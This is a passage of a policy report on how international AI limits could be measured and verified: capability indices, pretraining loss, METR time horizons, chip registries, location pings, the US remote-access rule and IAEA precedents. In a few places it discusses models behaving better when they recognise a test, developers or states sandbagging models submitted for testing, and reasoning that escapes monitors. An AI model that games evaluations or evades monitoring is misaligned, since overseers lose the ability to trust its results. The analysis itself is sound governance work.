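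Only the difference between *C* and *D* affects the expected score, so analysts must choose where the scale starts and how large a point is. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A limit of 150 on that scale means "no better than GPT-5 on these tests" and does not in itself measure danger.

Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no scale of AI ability has equal units like those of the Celsius scale. If so, Leader's 40 lost points and Challenger's 30 are not a reliable basis for comparing their sacrifices. The order in which states reach the limit is more reliable, because it depends only on which models are better.

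### A limit of 150 in December 2025

At the end of 2025, a limit of 150 on Epoch AI's public capability scores would have stopped OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which together had the only five models above it. The best Chinese model, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, scored 145.3, and the best French one, Mistral Medium 3, scored 134.9. If both companies had improved at 16.6 points a year, the rate Epoch AI estimates for the frontier, Alibaba would have reached the limit in under four months and Mistral in eleven.

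Each score has an error range, and a treaty would have to say what to do when the range includes the limit.

| Rule | Models stopped at 150 |
|---|---|
| The whole range must be above the limit | Gemini 3 Pro |
| The best estimate must be above the limit | Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.2, GPT-5 Pro, GPT-5.1 |
| Any part of the range may be above the limit | Those five, plus Claude Opus 4.5, o3-pro and Qwen3-Max |

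The last rule, which is the most cautious, would have stopped Alibaba's Qwen3-Max but not Grok 4, from the American company xAI, even though Grok 4 had a higher best estimate of 147.4. Qwen3-Max's range ran from 139.5 to 152.5, while Grok 4's ended just under the limit of 150. Qwen3-Max's range probably extended higher because fewer test results were available for it. A cautious rule is therefore more likely to stop models that have been tested less.

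The leading models have since scored far above 150. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on Anthropic's disclosures, Claude Fable 5.2 scores 179.4 on Anthropic's own version of the index, and an unreleased model from November scores 186.3. The online note *Epoch AI* points out that Anthropic's version uses mostly internal tests, so the two versions are not directly comparable. Even so, a limit of 150 would now require withdrawing models that people use every day.

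### Pachocki's proposal

Pretraining loss doesn't require any exam questions. Evaluators give the model a text it has not seen before and record the probability it assigned to each token that actually came next. If those probabilities are *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, then

loss = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*

A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so this model's perplexity would be 2, the same as if it were always choosing between two equally likely tokens.

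In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) proposed using this measure to compare developers and inform shared safety standards. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's figures on 22 November even though competitors would learn from them where it stood. As Kaplan summarizes the proposal, laboratories would adopt "common limits" based on loss and other measurements, and each would promise not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behavior had reached a certain milestone.

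overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) reports that the loss of OpenAI's models fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4, and that a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68. He prefers loss to ordinary tests because one number reflects many abilities, including some nobody has thought to test, and because it does not run into a maximum score as quickly. Developers can also measure loss before reinforcement learning begins, while a pooled test score comes later, when the dangerous model may already exist.

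It is hard to predict when a developer would reach a loss limit. Cotra and Denain (2026), who work at METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra has a loss of 0.761. Getting from there to 0.70 would take almost three years at the old rate but less than five months at the new one.

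The safety milestones could also favor states whose developers have more safety researchers. A developer with hundreds of them might reach a milestone quickly and move on, while a smaller developer might wait at the same limit for years.

### Kaplan's reply

Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December and published the losses of the company's own models in return. He calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three problems with using it to set limits.

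One is that loss doesn't register anything a model learns in reinforcement learning. His comparison of four OpenAI models, as 机器之心 reports it, makes this clear:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 came from a much larger pretraining run than its predecessors, while OpenAI made o1 and o3 with large amounts of reinforcement learning. A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. A capability limit of 145 would have stopped o3 and allowed GPT-4.5. Kaplan has an interest in the capability index because his company maintains it, but Epoch AI's public scores are similar to the company's, at 137.2 for GPT-4.5 and 146.8 for o3.

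In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov tried to measure how much progress would continue under a loss limit. He compared 19 reasoning models with downloadable weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026. Among models with the same loss, scores rose 6.9 index points a year, compared with 13.3 for the best downloadable models overall. A loss limit would therefore slow progress by half at most. Ivanov is unsure whether this applies to closed frontier models, especially if a loss limit made their developers work harder on improvements that don't depend on loss.

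If half of all progress continues under a loss limit, followers don't catch up fully. Suppose the limit is set at Leader's current loss, and Challenger is a year behind in both pretraining and later training. After a year, Challenger reaches the limit with a score of 150, but Leader has reached 155. Both then gain 5 points a year, so the gap stays at 5. Importer reaches the limit after four years, when Leader has 170, and stays 20 points behind. The gaps would shrink further only if Leader's later-stage methods spread.

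Kaplan also objects that developers could make their loss look worse while giving up almost nothing. They might change how they lower the learning rate at the end of pretraining, or train the model partly on a different objective, and then recover the lost quality during reinforcement learning. Customers don't pay for low pretraining loss. But to get a low score on a capability index, a company would have to sell a worse product or deceive its auditors.

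This argument is good for companies but weaker for states. A military laboratory has no customers to lose, so it could submit a deliberately weakened model for testing and keep the stronger one. Rival governments would probably worry most about such projects.

The last objection is that a limit on loss alone would push developers toward smaller pretrained models with much more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more dangerous. Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement learning environments, the practice tasks in which models earn rewards, and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. In automated audits of four recent Claude models, scores for misaligned behavior fell as the pretrained model got larger, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Kaplan calls this result preliminary. Fable 5.2 was the most likely to recognize that it was being tested,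 so it may have behaved better for that reason.

There is also evidence for Pachocki's view. OpenAI found that models with lower loss can do more without writing out their reasoning, which leaves less for human or automated monitors to read. Kaplan accepts this but expects better pretrained models to make better monitors too. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points to another of Anthropic's concerns, that laboratories held at a limit could use the time to find better training methods.

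Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add measures of the finished model's general ability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. He would also have developers wait before using a new internal model to improve AI. So the two companies disagree more about which measure should trigger limits than about whether to have them.

### Different methods and different units

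*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) warned that progress outside pretraining could make regulation more complex and lead to new forms of competition. A loss limit would favor the state that relied least on pretraining. Challenger could improve small models with reinforcement learning, or train them on the answers of Leader's models. Leader would call that a loophole, because the models' loss might stay well above the minimum allowed while their scores kept rising.

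Leader might still come out ahead. Reinforcement learning takes chips and tasks that people have to design. If it became the main way to improve models, Leader's eightfold advantage in chips would matter more. Importer has few chips and probably few such tasks, so it would gain little from the loophole.

Negotiators would first need a common unit. Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that each laboratory measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so only the shapes of the curves are comparable. OpenAI's test text, for example, comes from the company's own code. Claude Fable 5.2's loss of 0.237 and GPT-6.2 Astra's of 0.761 therefore do not show that Claude is three times better.

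Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points to the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, as another source of confusion. Developers use different tokenizers. Suppose two models predict a 100-character sentence equally well, with a total loss of 20. If one tokenizer cuts the sentence into 25 tokens and the other into 20, the losses per token are 0.8 and 1.0, but the loss per character is 0.2 for both models.

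Ivanov made a correction of this kind. He also found that web text, code and a mixture of other material gave closely related results, so the choice of text may matter less than critics fear. But he tested only downloadable models. To compare closed models, inspectors would need access to the pretrained versions, which companies rarely release. They would also need to keep the test text secret, or developers could train on it.

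### Why abilities are getting harder to measure

Pooled scores have their own measurement problems, which get worse as models improve. METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, with length measured by how long the task takes a human expert. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's November update (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds in the rest of its title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

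A state whose developers concentrate on programming and mathematics could reach a limit early, while its models still had poor judgment. METR's original tests had shown the time horizon doubling every four months. The update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one, models designed evaluations for METR's researchers, and the staff judged none of the evaluations useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments worse than humans did. Models remain much better at work that a computer can check, such as code. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* likewise finds the recent speed-up concentrated in programming and mathematics.

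Long tasks are expensive to calibrate because somebody has to pay experts to do them first. Cotra (2026) explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that METR had few very long tasks and had often estimated the human times instead of measuring them. Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95 percent range of 5.3 to 66 hours. If the horizon doubles every four months, that range covers more than 14 months of progress. Leader is only a year ahead of Challenger, so a test this imprecise could not reliably show which of them had crossed the limit.

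The trend in models' time horizons is easier to measure than the horizon of any one model. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis with more uncertainty about how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent, but a systematic error in the human times could shift a model's horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. This is awkward for a treaty, because a limit depends on the horizon itself. Equal proportional increases in the horizon also aren't equally difficult. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, estimates that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

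Test results may overstate what models can do at work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared time horizons estimated from index scores with the tasks that AI completes inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80 percent success rate, the estimates were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. If Naam is right, a limit based on tests could stop Leader well before its models were as useful or as dangerous as their scores suggested.

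The measures behind the two kinds of capability limit can also show different rates of progress. OpenAI's loss began falling faster in 2026, while Epoch AI's index and METR's own showed no matching change. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR suggested on 5 December, only as a hypothesis, that models may differ in how well they use additional output. If that is correct, the length of answer that testers allow could determine which of two models is over the limit.

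### Who pays for testing

Some testing costs are the same for every model, so they burden small developers most. Suppose a full set of tests costs $5 million and an H100 costs $2 an hour. Importer's planned training run, on 290 chips for 100 days, would cost about $1.4 million, so the tests would cost more than three times as much. Leader's run would cost about $1.4 billion, and the tests would add less than half a percent.

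Tests for specific dangers need even more preparation. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes a trial in which novices act out the main steps of a biological attack, some with access to the model and some without. Evaluators compare how often each group succeeds. A country would need specialists, volunteers and secure premises to run such a trial, and would have to repeat it as models changed.

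A state without an evaluation institute would have to rely on an outside evaluator. METR is one of the most experienced, yet METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that limited capacity may force it to skip some releases. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), its first Frontier Risk Report covered internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which are all American companies. A developer in Jakarta that needed a test before release could wait a long time for one.

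States without institutes would also struggle to check Leader's results. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers. Importer's government would be unlikely to see more than METR was allowed to publish.

If most of the tests are in English, they will probably understate what a model built for Swahili or Bengali can do. Inspectors who know the score is unreliable will give it a wide error range. A cautious rule could then stop the model, as it would have stopped Qwen3-Max, even though a low score would normally give the developer more room under the limit. To avoid this, the developer would have to pay for translated tests and for human experts to calibrate them, while developers working in English could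 use existing tests.

Publishers of downloadable models face a different problem, because a model's score can rise after release. Anyone with the files can train the model further, and the publisher cannot recall it. Ivanov's figures give a rough idea of the safety margin this might require. If outsiders could add 6.9 points a year by applying newer methods, a model would have to score no more than about 129 at release to stay under 150 for three years. Most outsiders would probably add less, but the publisher has to plan for the most capable ones.

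That margin would affect China more than the United States. In Epoch AI's 2025 scores, the three best models listed as downloadable were Chinese, scoring about 145, while OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored 139.6. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can restrict it if someone discovers a new ability, so it could release a model much closer to the limit. Countries like Importer would also lose, since they may depend on downloadable models they could not have trained themselves.

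### Who writes the tests

The best argument for capability limits is that they target the danger most directly. Scher and colleagues would have preferred them for this reason if anyone could predict a model's abilities before training. Unlike a fixed cap on training compute, a capability limit also covers the same abilities as methods improve, so developers cannot escape it by training more efficiently.

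A general score is only a proxy for danger. A model could reach 150 by doing well at chess, tax law and translation, while a model with a lower score could be better at designing pathogens. Drafters could instead limit particular abilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, but they would then depend on expensive trials that few states can run.

Whoever writes the tests also strongly influences whom a limit stops. Suppose Leader's best model has an ability of 160 in programming and 140 in biology, while Challenger's has 140 in programming and 160 in biology. If 80 percent of the tests are in programming, Leader's model averages 156 and Challenger's 144, so a limit of 150 stops only Leader. If 80 percent are in biology, the same limit stops only Challenger. Each government could give a credible scientific reason for the mix of tests that favors it.

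The dispute would continue even after the parties agreed on a mixture of tests. Tests become less informative over time, so someone has to keep writing new ones, and each addition changes the estimates for all models. A model that passed at 149 could be rated 151 a year later, even if its files had not changed. The settings testers use also affect the results. For Anthropic's index, Claude models run in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's models in the public one, which may make Claude look relatively stronger.

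Publishing the questions would let outsiders check them, but developers could then train a model on the answers, or train it to answer wrongly. Keeping the questions secret avoids this, but a government told that its country's model is over the limit then has little reason to believe the result. The Chinese government would be unlikely to halt its best laboratory because an American institute had reported a score of 151 on questions that no Chinese official had seen.

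## Who pays for chip registries and location checks?

Importing states would bear most of the burden of a chip registry based on exporters' records, because the registry would list all their chips but few of those held by states that make their own. Inspectors would have to enter factories in the chip-making states to cover those states as well. Governments would still have to agree on who counts the chips, who sees the records and who pays, even though counting chips doesn't require secret exam questions.

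### How a registry would work

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a registry that would develop in stages. It would start with a unique identity number for each state-of-the-art chip. Later stages would add a chain of custody (a complete record of who has held each chip), random audits, and security features inside the chips. The MIRI draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would also track new chips from production onward. A full registry might work roughly like this:

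1. At the factory, the manufacturer gives each working chip a number, preferably stored in the chip itself so that nobody can swap the labels, and reports it to the registry.
2. When a chip changes hands, the seller and the buyer each report the sale and the address where the chip will run. If the two reports disagree, the registry's staff ask why. Owners also report chips they move or scrap.
3. At intervals, the owner confirms where each chip is, either by signing a declaration or by letting the chip answer an electronic signal.
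4. Inspectors visit data centers, read the numbers on a sample of chips and compare them with the registry. They can also check whether the building's electricity use fits the number of chips its owner declared.

Millions of chips are already in use without such records. Scher and colleagues would search for them using mandatory reports, sales records, electricity data, whistleblowers, surprise inspections and intelligence agencies. A state with a small intelligence service would contribute little to this search and would have trouble disputing an American or Chinese claim that it was hiding chips.

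The electronic signal in step 3 is often called a ping. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key stored inside, and the server times the reply. Since no signal can outrun light, the time sets a maximum distance:

maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time / 2

Signals in optical fiber travel about 200,000 kilometers per second, so each millisecond of round-trip time allows for a distance of at most 100 kilometers. A chip that answers a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds is no more than 500 kilometers away. It can't be in Hong Kong, about 2,600 kilometers away, because a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds.

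A slow reply proves much less, because the chip may be far away or the network may be slow. Countries with poor connections would therefore get more false alarms and need more servers nearby or more inspections. A ping also can't show who is using the chip. For example, a company in Shanghai can rent a chip in Malaysia without moving it.

Belfield describes another electronic check, in which an auditor sends puzzles to randomly chosen chips. A chip that fails to answer in time may be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor learns whether the chip was in use, but not what it was running.

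### How many chips inspectors have to check

Inspectors can't read the number on every chip, so they need to decide how large a sample is enough. If a share *f* of a state's chips is missing and inspectors look for *n* randomly chosen chips, the chance that they notice at least one missing chip is

1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

The table gives the sample each of the three invented states would need for a 95 percent chance.

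| What inspectors want to notice | Leader | Challenger | Importer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent of the state's chips missing | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| 1,000 chips missing | 30,000 | 3,700 | 150 |

If inspectors look for a missing 1 percent of chips, they check 300 in every state. But 1 percent is 100,000 chips in Leader and only 500 in Importer, so Importer is inspected as much as Leader for a much smaller danger. If inspectors look for 1,000 missing chips instead, they check about 0.3 percent of each state's stock, and nearly all the work is in Leader. Importer should prefer the second rule. Leader could reasonably complain that 30,000 checks would disrupt its data centers, though it could spread them over hundreds of sites.

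### The Secure Chips Agreement

Belfield's registry would support a Secure Chips Agreement modeled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. An International AI Agency would certify each state's rules for frontier AI, and a state without certified rules could not import advanced chips.

To qualify, a state might eventually have to require its AI companies to submit risk assessments before large training runs, protect their models from theft, report how they use large data centers and accept audits, and pass independent safety tests before releasing a model. Belfield expects frontier training to involve only five to ten of the world's biggest companies, so a country with no such company might never apply most of these rules. It would still have to pass the laws and employ people who could satisfy the agency.

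The plan depends on a few companies controlling the supply of chips. According to Belfield, each of the dual-use goods on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three. A buyer that lost its certificate would have few other places to buy chips.

This could be better for an importing state than the present system. Published conditions are easier to plan around than a foreign official's case-by-case decisions, and Belfield's agency would also promote research and help countries share the benefits of AI. But if the three invented states lost their certificates, Importer would lose all its new chips, Challenger would lose half, and Leader, which has the most chips, would lose none because it doesn't import any.

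Importing states might also have little influence over the standard. Belfield suggests that the agency could grow out of the international network of AI safety institutes, whose founding members were the United States, Britain, the European Union's AI Office, Singapore, South Korea, Japan, Canada, Australia, France, Germany and Italy. These members are all rich, and they do not include Malaysia, Indonesia, Brazil or India.

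Scher and colleagues add controls on the materials and equipment for making chips, so that a state outside their treaty could not easily start making its own. They also plan for sanctions and visa bans. Their draft offers members security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. These terms give a small state good reasons to sign, but it would do so largely because refusing would be worse.

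### Chips that never cross a border

The cheapest registry would use the records of exporters, who already know what they ship abroad. If each invented state's present stock came from the same sources as its new chips, exporters would have records for all 50,000 of Importer's chips, 625,000 of Challenger's and none of Leader's. The registry would therefore cover 675,000 of the 11.3 million chips, or 6 percent.

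To find the rest, inspectors would have to count chips at the factories that make them. They could count the wafers (silicon discs that each hold dozens of chips) entering a factory, but they would also need to know what fraction of the chips worked. Suppose a factory processes 20,000 wafers a year, each with room for 60 large chips. It would produce 720,000 working chips if 60 percent worked and 840,000 if 70 percent did. A manufacturer that understated this fraction by ten percentage points could hide 120,000 chips a year, more than twice Importer's whole stock.

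Manufacturers guard this fraction closely because it reveals their costs to customers and rivals. Some factories also make chips for weapons, and governments guard information about those chips even more closely. Inspectors could instead count chips later, when workers combine them with memory and seal them in a package, which would reveal less about the manufacturing process. But a dishonest manufacturer might then send some unfinished chips to a secret packaging plant, so inspectors would probably want to see both stages.

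Challenger would face both kinds of check, with export licenses for the chips it buys and factory inspections for those it makes. Leader would face only the factory inspections and Importer only the import checks. In reality, much of the factory inspection for American chips would take place in Taiwan, which most states don't recognize and which couldn't join most treaties. This problem may be easier to solve than it sounds, since the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) already inspects Taiwan's nuclear plants under an arrangement involving the United States, even though Taiwan is not a member.

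### What an importing state would pay

Suppose the registry costs each state $10 million a year for an office, software and trained staff. That is $1 a chip for Leader, $8 for Challenger and $200 for Importer.

Some of the real cost would rise with the number of chips. If each state paid $5 million plus $1 for each chip, the costs per chip would be $1.50, $5 and $101. Importer would still pay about 67 times as much per chip as Leader.

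If an hour on one chip is worth $2, even a cost of $200 per chip equals only 100 hours of use, or about 1 percent of a year. A government may worry more about finding a few dozen people who understand both AI chips and customs law, and about competing with foreign data center companies to hire them.

Delay would probably cost more. If Importer ordered 10,000 chips and waited six months for a license, it would lose about $88 million worth of computing at $2 per chip per hour, almost nine times the registry's annual cost. Importer would recover some of this because chips that arrive later also wear out later, but by then they would have to compete with newer ones. Leader would avoid this delay if the registry recorded its domestically made chips without requiring approval first.

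A cut in supply is worse than a delay. If Importer needs to replace a fifth of its 50,000 chips each year, a two-year interruption would leave it with 30,000. An agreed registry could limit this risk by requiring suppliers to keep selling to states in good standing, but a supplier could still refuse.

Importer also has more to lose than Leader from each inspection. The draft by Scher and colleagues initially gives inspectors ongoing physical access to chips. In a country with two or three AI data centers, one building might handle work for the health ministry, the largest bank and the army. A visit there could reveal much of the country's AI activity, while a visit to one of Leader's hundreds of sites would reveal a small part of Leader's. Tamper-resistant monitoring inside chips could replace some visits, but it is still unfinished, and importing states would have to trust hardware that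 another country had designed to report on them.

### The US rule of November 2026

The United States already imposes several of these burdens unilaterally. Its export control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security, filed *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) on 16 November, and the rule took effect three days later. It requires a license to send advanced chips to any overseas data center that will supply a "significant volume" of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. A company based elsewhere also counts if its ultimate parent is in one of those places. Commercial recommender systems, such as software that suggests products to online shoppers, are exempt.

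Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, the measure that the withdrawn AI Diffusion Rule used for its country quotas. That is about 760 H100s. In 100 days at 40 percent of peak speed, they could do about 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP of training, slightly less than DeepSeek needed for V3. The threshold is therefore well below what a frontier training run needs, but high enough to spare ordinary small customers.

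Operators can't avoid the rule by splitting a customer's work among several buildings, because the Bureau counts linked data centers that share work together. They must also investigate who directly or indirectly owns their customers. A data center that starts serving Chinese companies years after buying its chips needs a license at that point. Operators that already served such companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a license or risk losing future supplies.

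A second part of the rule covers Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the Bureau sees a high risk that buyers will pass chips on illegally. Companies there need a license for advanced chips whoever their customers are, but companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter files reports. The Bureau may have good reason to trust companies it can easily punish, but the exemption gives American cloud companies an advantage in these markets, because their non-American competitors have to wait for permission to buy the same chips.

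Governments can also face penalties for what private companies do. The Bureau plans to watch for countries that "tolerate evasion" and says it may respond with import restrictions, stricter licenses or a lower status in the export control system. Foreign governments can comment on the rule until 19 January, but they cannot vote on it or appeal to a neutral body.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) presents the rule as a way to stop Chinese companies from getting around existing controls by renting chips abroad. The rule doesn't limit how many chips American companies use at home. An agreed registry could collect much of the same information about sales, owners and locations, but every party would have to supply it and could expect to see at least some of the results.

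### Malaysia asks for a list

In early December, Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told parliament that the government was struggling to enforce the American rules because it lacked proper records of who bought advanced chips in the country, according to CNA's *Malaysia asks US for names of firms importing advanced Nvidia chips* (2026). He asked how Washington expected enforcement "if we don't even know who are importing these chips", and requested a list of the buyers.

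The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026) adds that Malaysia would use the list to track shipments in a public registry. Meanwhile, the government has ordered the operators of 117 approved data center projects not to deal with seven companies that the United States blacklisted in November over suspected diversion of chips to China. So Malaysia has taken on enforcement before getting the records it needs.

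Malaysia has attracted nearly $100 billion of data center investment since 2021, and analysts warn that closer scrutiny could slow the industry's growth, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). The Star's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, investigates alleged re-exports* (2026) reported that two days after the US chip rule appeared, Malaysia was asking for clarification of the rule's license requirements and of how it treats data centers that serve third parties. By 6 December the prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, had asked two ministers to meet chipmakers and assess the impact. Tens of thousands of jobs could be affected, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian PM Anwar wants ministers to assess impact of US chip restrictions* (2026).

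Anwar has refused some American conditions. The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026) reports that he would accept a condition that chips American companies make in Malaysia can go only to the United States, saying "we have no other choice" if Malaysia wants to advance its electronics industry. He would not accept a ban on Chinese or other foreign companies investing in Malaysia and making chips there for their own markets. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, rejected a related American complaint, calling claims that Singapore has excess capacity "misguided and wrong".

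India is not among the five countries, so its companies can generally buy advanced chips without a license, unless they plan to supply too much computing power to Chinese customers. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates do need licenses, because the rule restores an older requirement for a group of countries that includes them. Both have bargained directly with Washington. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed the Emirati company G42 and the Saudi company Humain to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips each, on condition that they met security and reporting requirements. A rich state with energy and money to invest can negotiate an individual deal, but a poorer importer would probably have to take the standard terms.

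### The Chip Security Act

The United States may soon add location checks. The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require exported AI chips to have a security mechanism that shows whether someone has diverted them. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 would give the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement (quoted in Rehman 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*).

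The Commerce Department would choose the mechanism, which could be a ping, a periodic inspection or a declaration by the company, and its choice would also determine who pays. A ping requires the manufacturer to add software or hardware, but the cost per chip is small when spread over millions of chips. Inspections take staff time at each data center and let foreigners into the building. Declarations cost little, but smugglers can easily file false ones.

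Chip companies have given conflicting accounts of whether pings would work. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, said Nvidia's own staff had told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster said they never put this in writing, and Nvidia didn't confirm it. Nvidia has commercial reasons to resist a feature that foreign customers might dislike, so its private answer is probably better evidence of what is technically possible.

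Rehman, who has no legal training, objects that the bill's "periodic" inspections could take place at predictable times. An owner who knew the date could bring in borrowed chips or move suspicious ones out. Random visits would work better but would disrupt honest owners more.

By mid-November senators were considering adding three chip security bills, including the Act, to the annual defense bill. On 3 December Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reported that the chair of the Senate Banking Committee had for the first time backed a slate of bills restricting chip sales to China. The endorsement improved the chances of chip legislation in general, although the report didn't name the Chip Security Act.

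The version Rehman quotes applies to chips exported to a foreign country or transferred within one. It would not require location checks for chips that an American company buys and uses at home. This makes sense for catching smugglers, but it leaves out most of the chips that an international limit would need to count.

### Nuclear inspections in Japan, Canada and Germany

Since the 1970s, nuclear inspections have raised the same question of who should bear the burden. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires its parties to let the IAEA check that they aren't diverting nuclear material to weapons, but it exempts the five it recognizes as nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China.

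The IAEA's checks on nuclear material resemble a registry. Each state reports how much material it has and where, and operators record every movement. Inspectors then measure samples, seal containers and install cameras. The IAEA designs these checks to detect the loss of a "significant quantity", roughly the amount needed for a bomb, which is 8 kilograms for plutonium.

The amount of inspection depends mainly on the type and quantity of material. For a plant that handles plutonium or uranium enriched to more than 5 percent (except reactors and sealed stores), the IAEA's model agreement limits routine inspection to this many person-days a year:

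30 × √*E*

Here *E* is the plant's stock or yearly throughput, whichever is larger, in "effective kilograms", which for plutonium are ordinary kilograms. The maximum can't fall below 450 person-days, however small the plant. A plant with 225 kilograms of plutonium could face up to 450 person-days of inspection, one with 900 kilograms up to 900, and one with 3,600 kilograms up to 1,800. Because of the square root, the maximum inspection per kilogram falls as plants grow.

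If the same relation applied to chips, Leader would receive about 14 times as much inspection as Importer, though it has 200 times as many chips. Each of Importer's chips would therefore get about 14 times as much inspection as each of Leader's.

A few peaceful countries with large nuclear industries received most of the inspections, though none of them was the country that most worried other governments. Japan, Canada and Germany together accounted for roughly 60 percent of the IAEA's inspection effort around 1990, according to commonly cited estimates. Japan was separating plutonium from used fuel, Germany had large fuel plants, and Canada's reactors could be refueled while running, so inspectors couldn't simply count the fuel during a yearly shutdown.

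Iraq had declared little nuclear material, so inspectors visited only about twice a year. After the 1991 Gulf War, they discovered that Iraq had been running a secret nuclear weapons program, partly at the same site as its declared reactors. A chip registry could have the same weakness. If inspections follow registered chips, inspectors will spend most of their time in the data centers of companies that obey the rules, because smuggled chips won't be in the registry.

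The IAEA responded to Iraq by asking states for more information and wider access. Japan and Canada agreed, and the agency reduced their routine inspections in the mid-2000s after it found no sign of undeclared activity. Accepting wider access could therefore lead to fewer routine inspections, but a state had to reveal more first.

### The weapon states' voluntary offers

West Germany, Japan and Italy had complained about unequal inspections before the treaty was finished. They feared that inspectors would interrupt production and pass industrial secrets to competitors, while American and British companies selling the same reactors and fuel would face no inspections. They objected on commercial grounds as well as over status, because all these countries hoped to export nuclear technology.

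On 2 December 1967 President Lyndon Johnson offered to let the IAEA inspect American nuclear facilities, except those with direct national security significance. Britain made a similar offer two days later. France, the Soviet Union and China eventually followed, and the last of the five agreements took effect in 1989.

Under these voluntary offers, a weapon state lists the facilities that the IAEA may inspect. The IAEA chooses among them, and the state can remove a facility from the list. The United States offered more than 200, but the IAEA has usually inspected only a few, because its budget is limited and it learns little about the spread of nuclear weapons by checking a country that already has thousands. The offers answered part of the German and Japanese complaint by showing that American companies would accept the same inspectors in principle, but the work of inspection remained unequal.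 West Germany didn't ratify the treaty until 1975, and Japan didn't until 1976.

Voluntary inspections of the five recognized nuclear powers can work in a treaty meant to stop more states from getting nuclear weapons, because those inspections mainly serve to reassure everyone else. But an AI limit would have to restrain the states that are already ahead. If inspections were divided in proportion to each state's chips, Leader would receive 88 percent of them, Challenger 11 percent and Importer less than half a percent. If Leader and Challenger were exempt, as the nuclear powers are, Importer would receive all of them.

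Leader might offer to open nearly all its data centers but keep 5 percent of its chips off the list for national security reasons. That would be more generous than any offer a nuclear power has made, but it would leave 500,000 chips uninspected. That is ten times Importer's stock and more than enough for a 100-day training run of 10^27 FLOP.

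## Are the easiest metrics to verify also the least even-handed?

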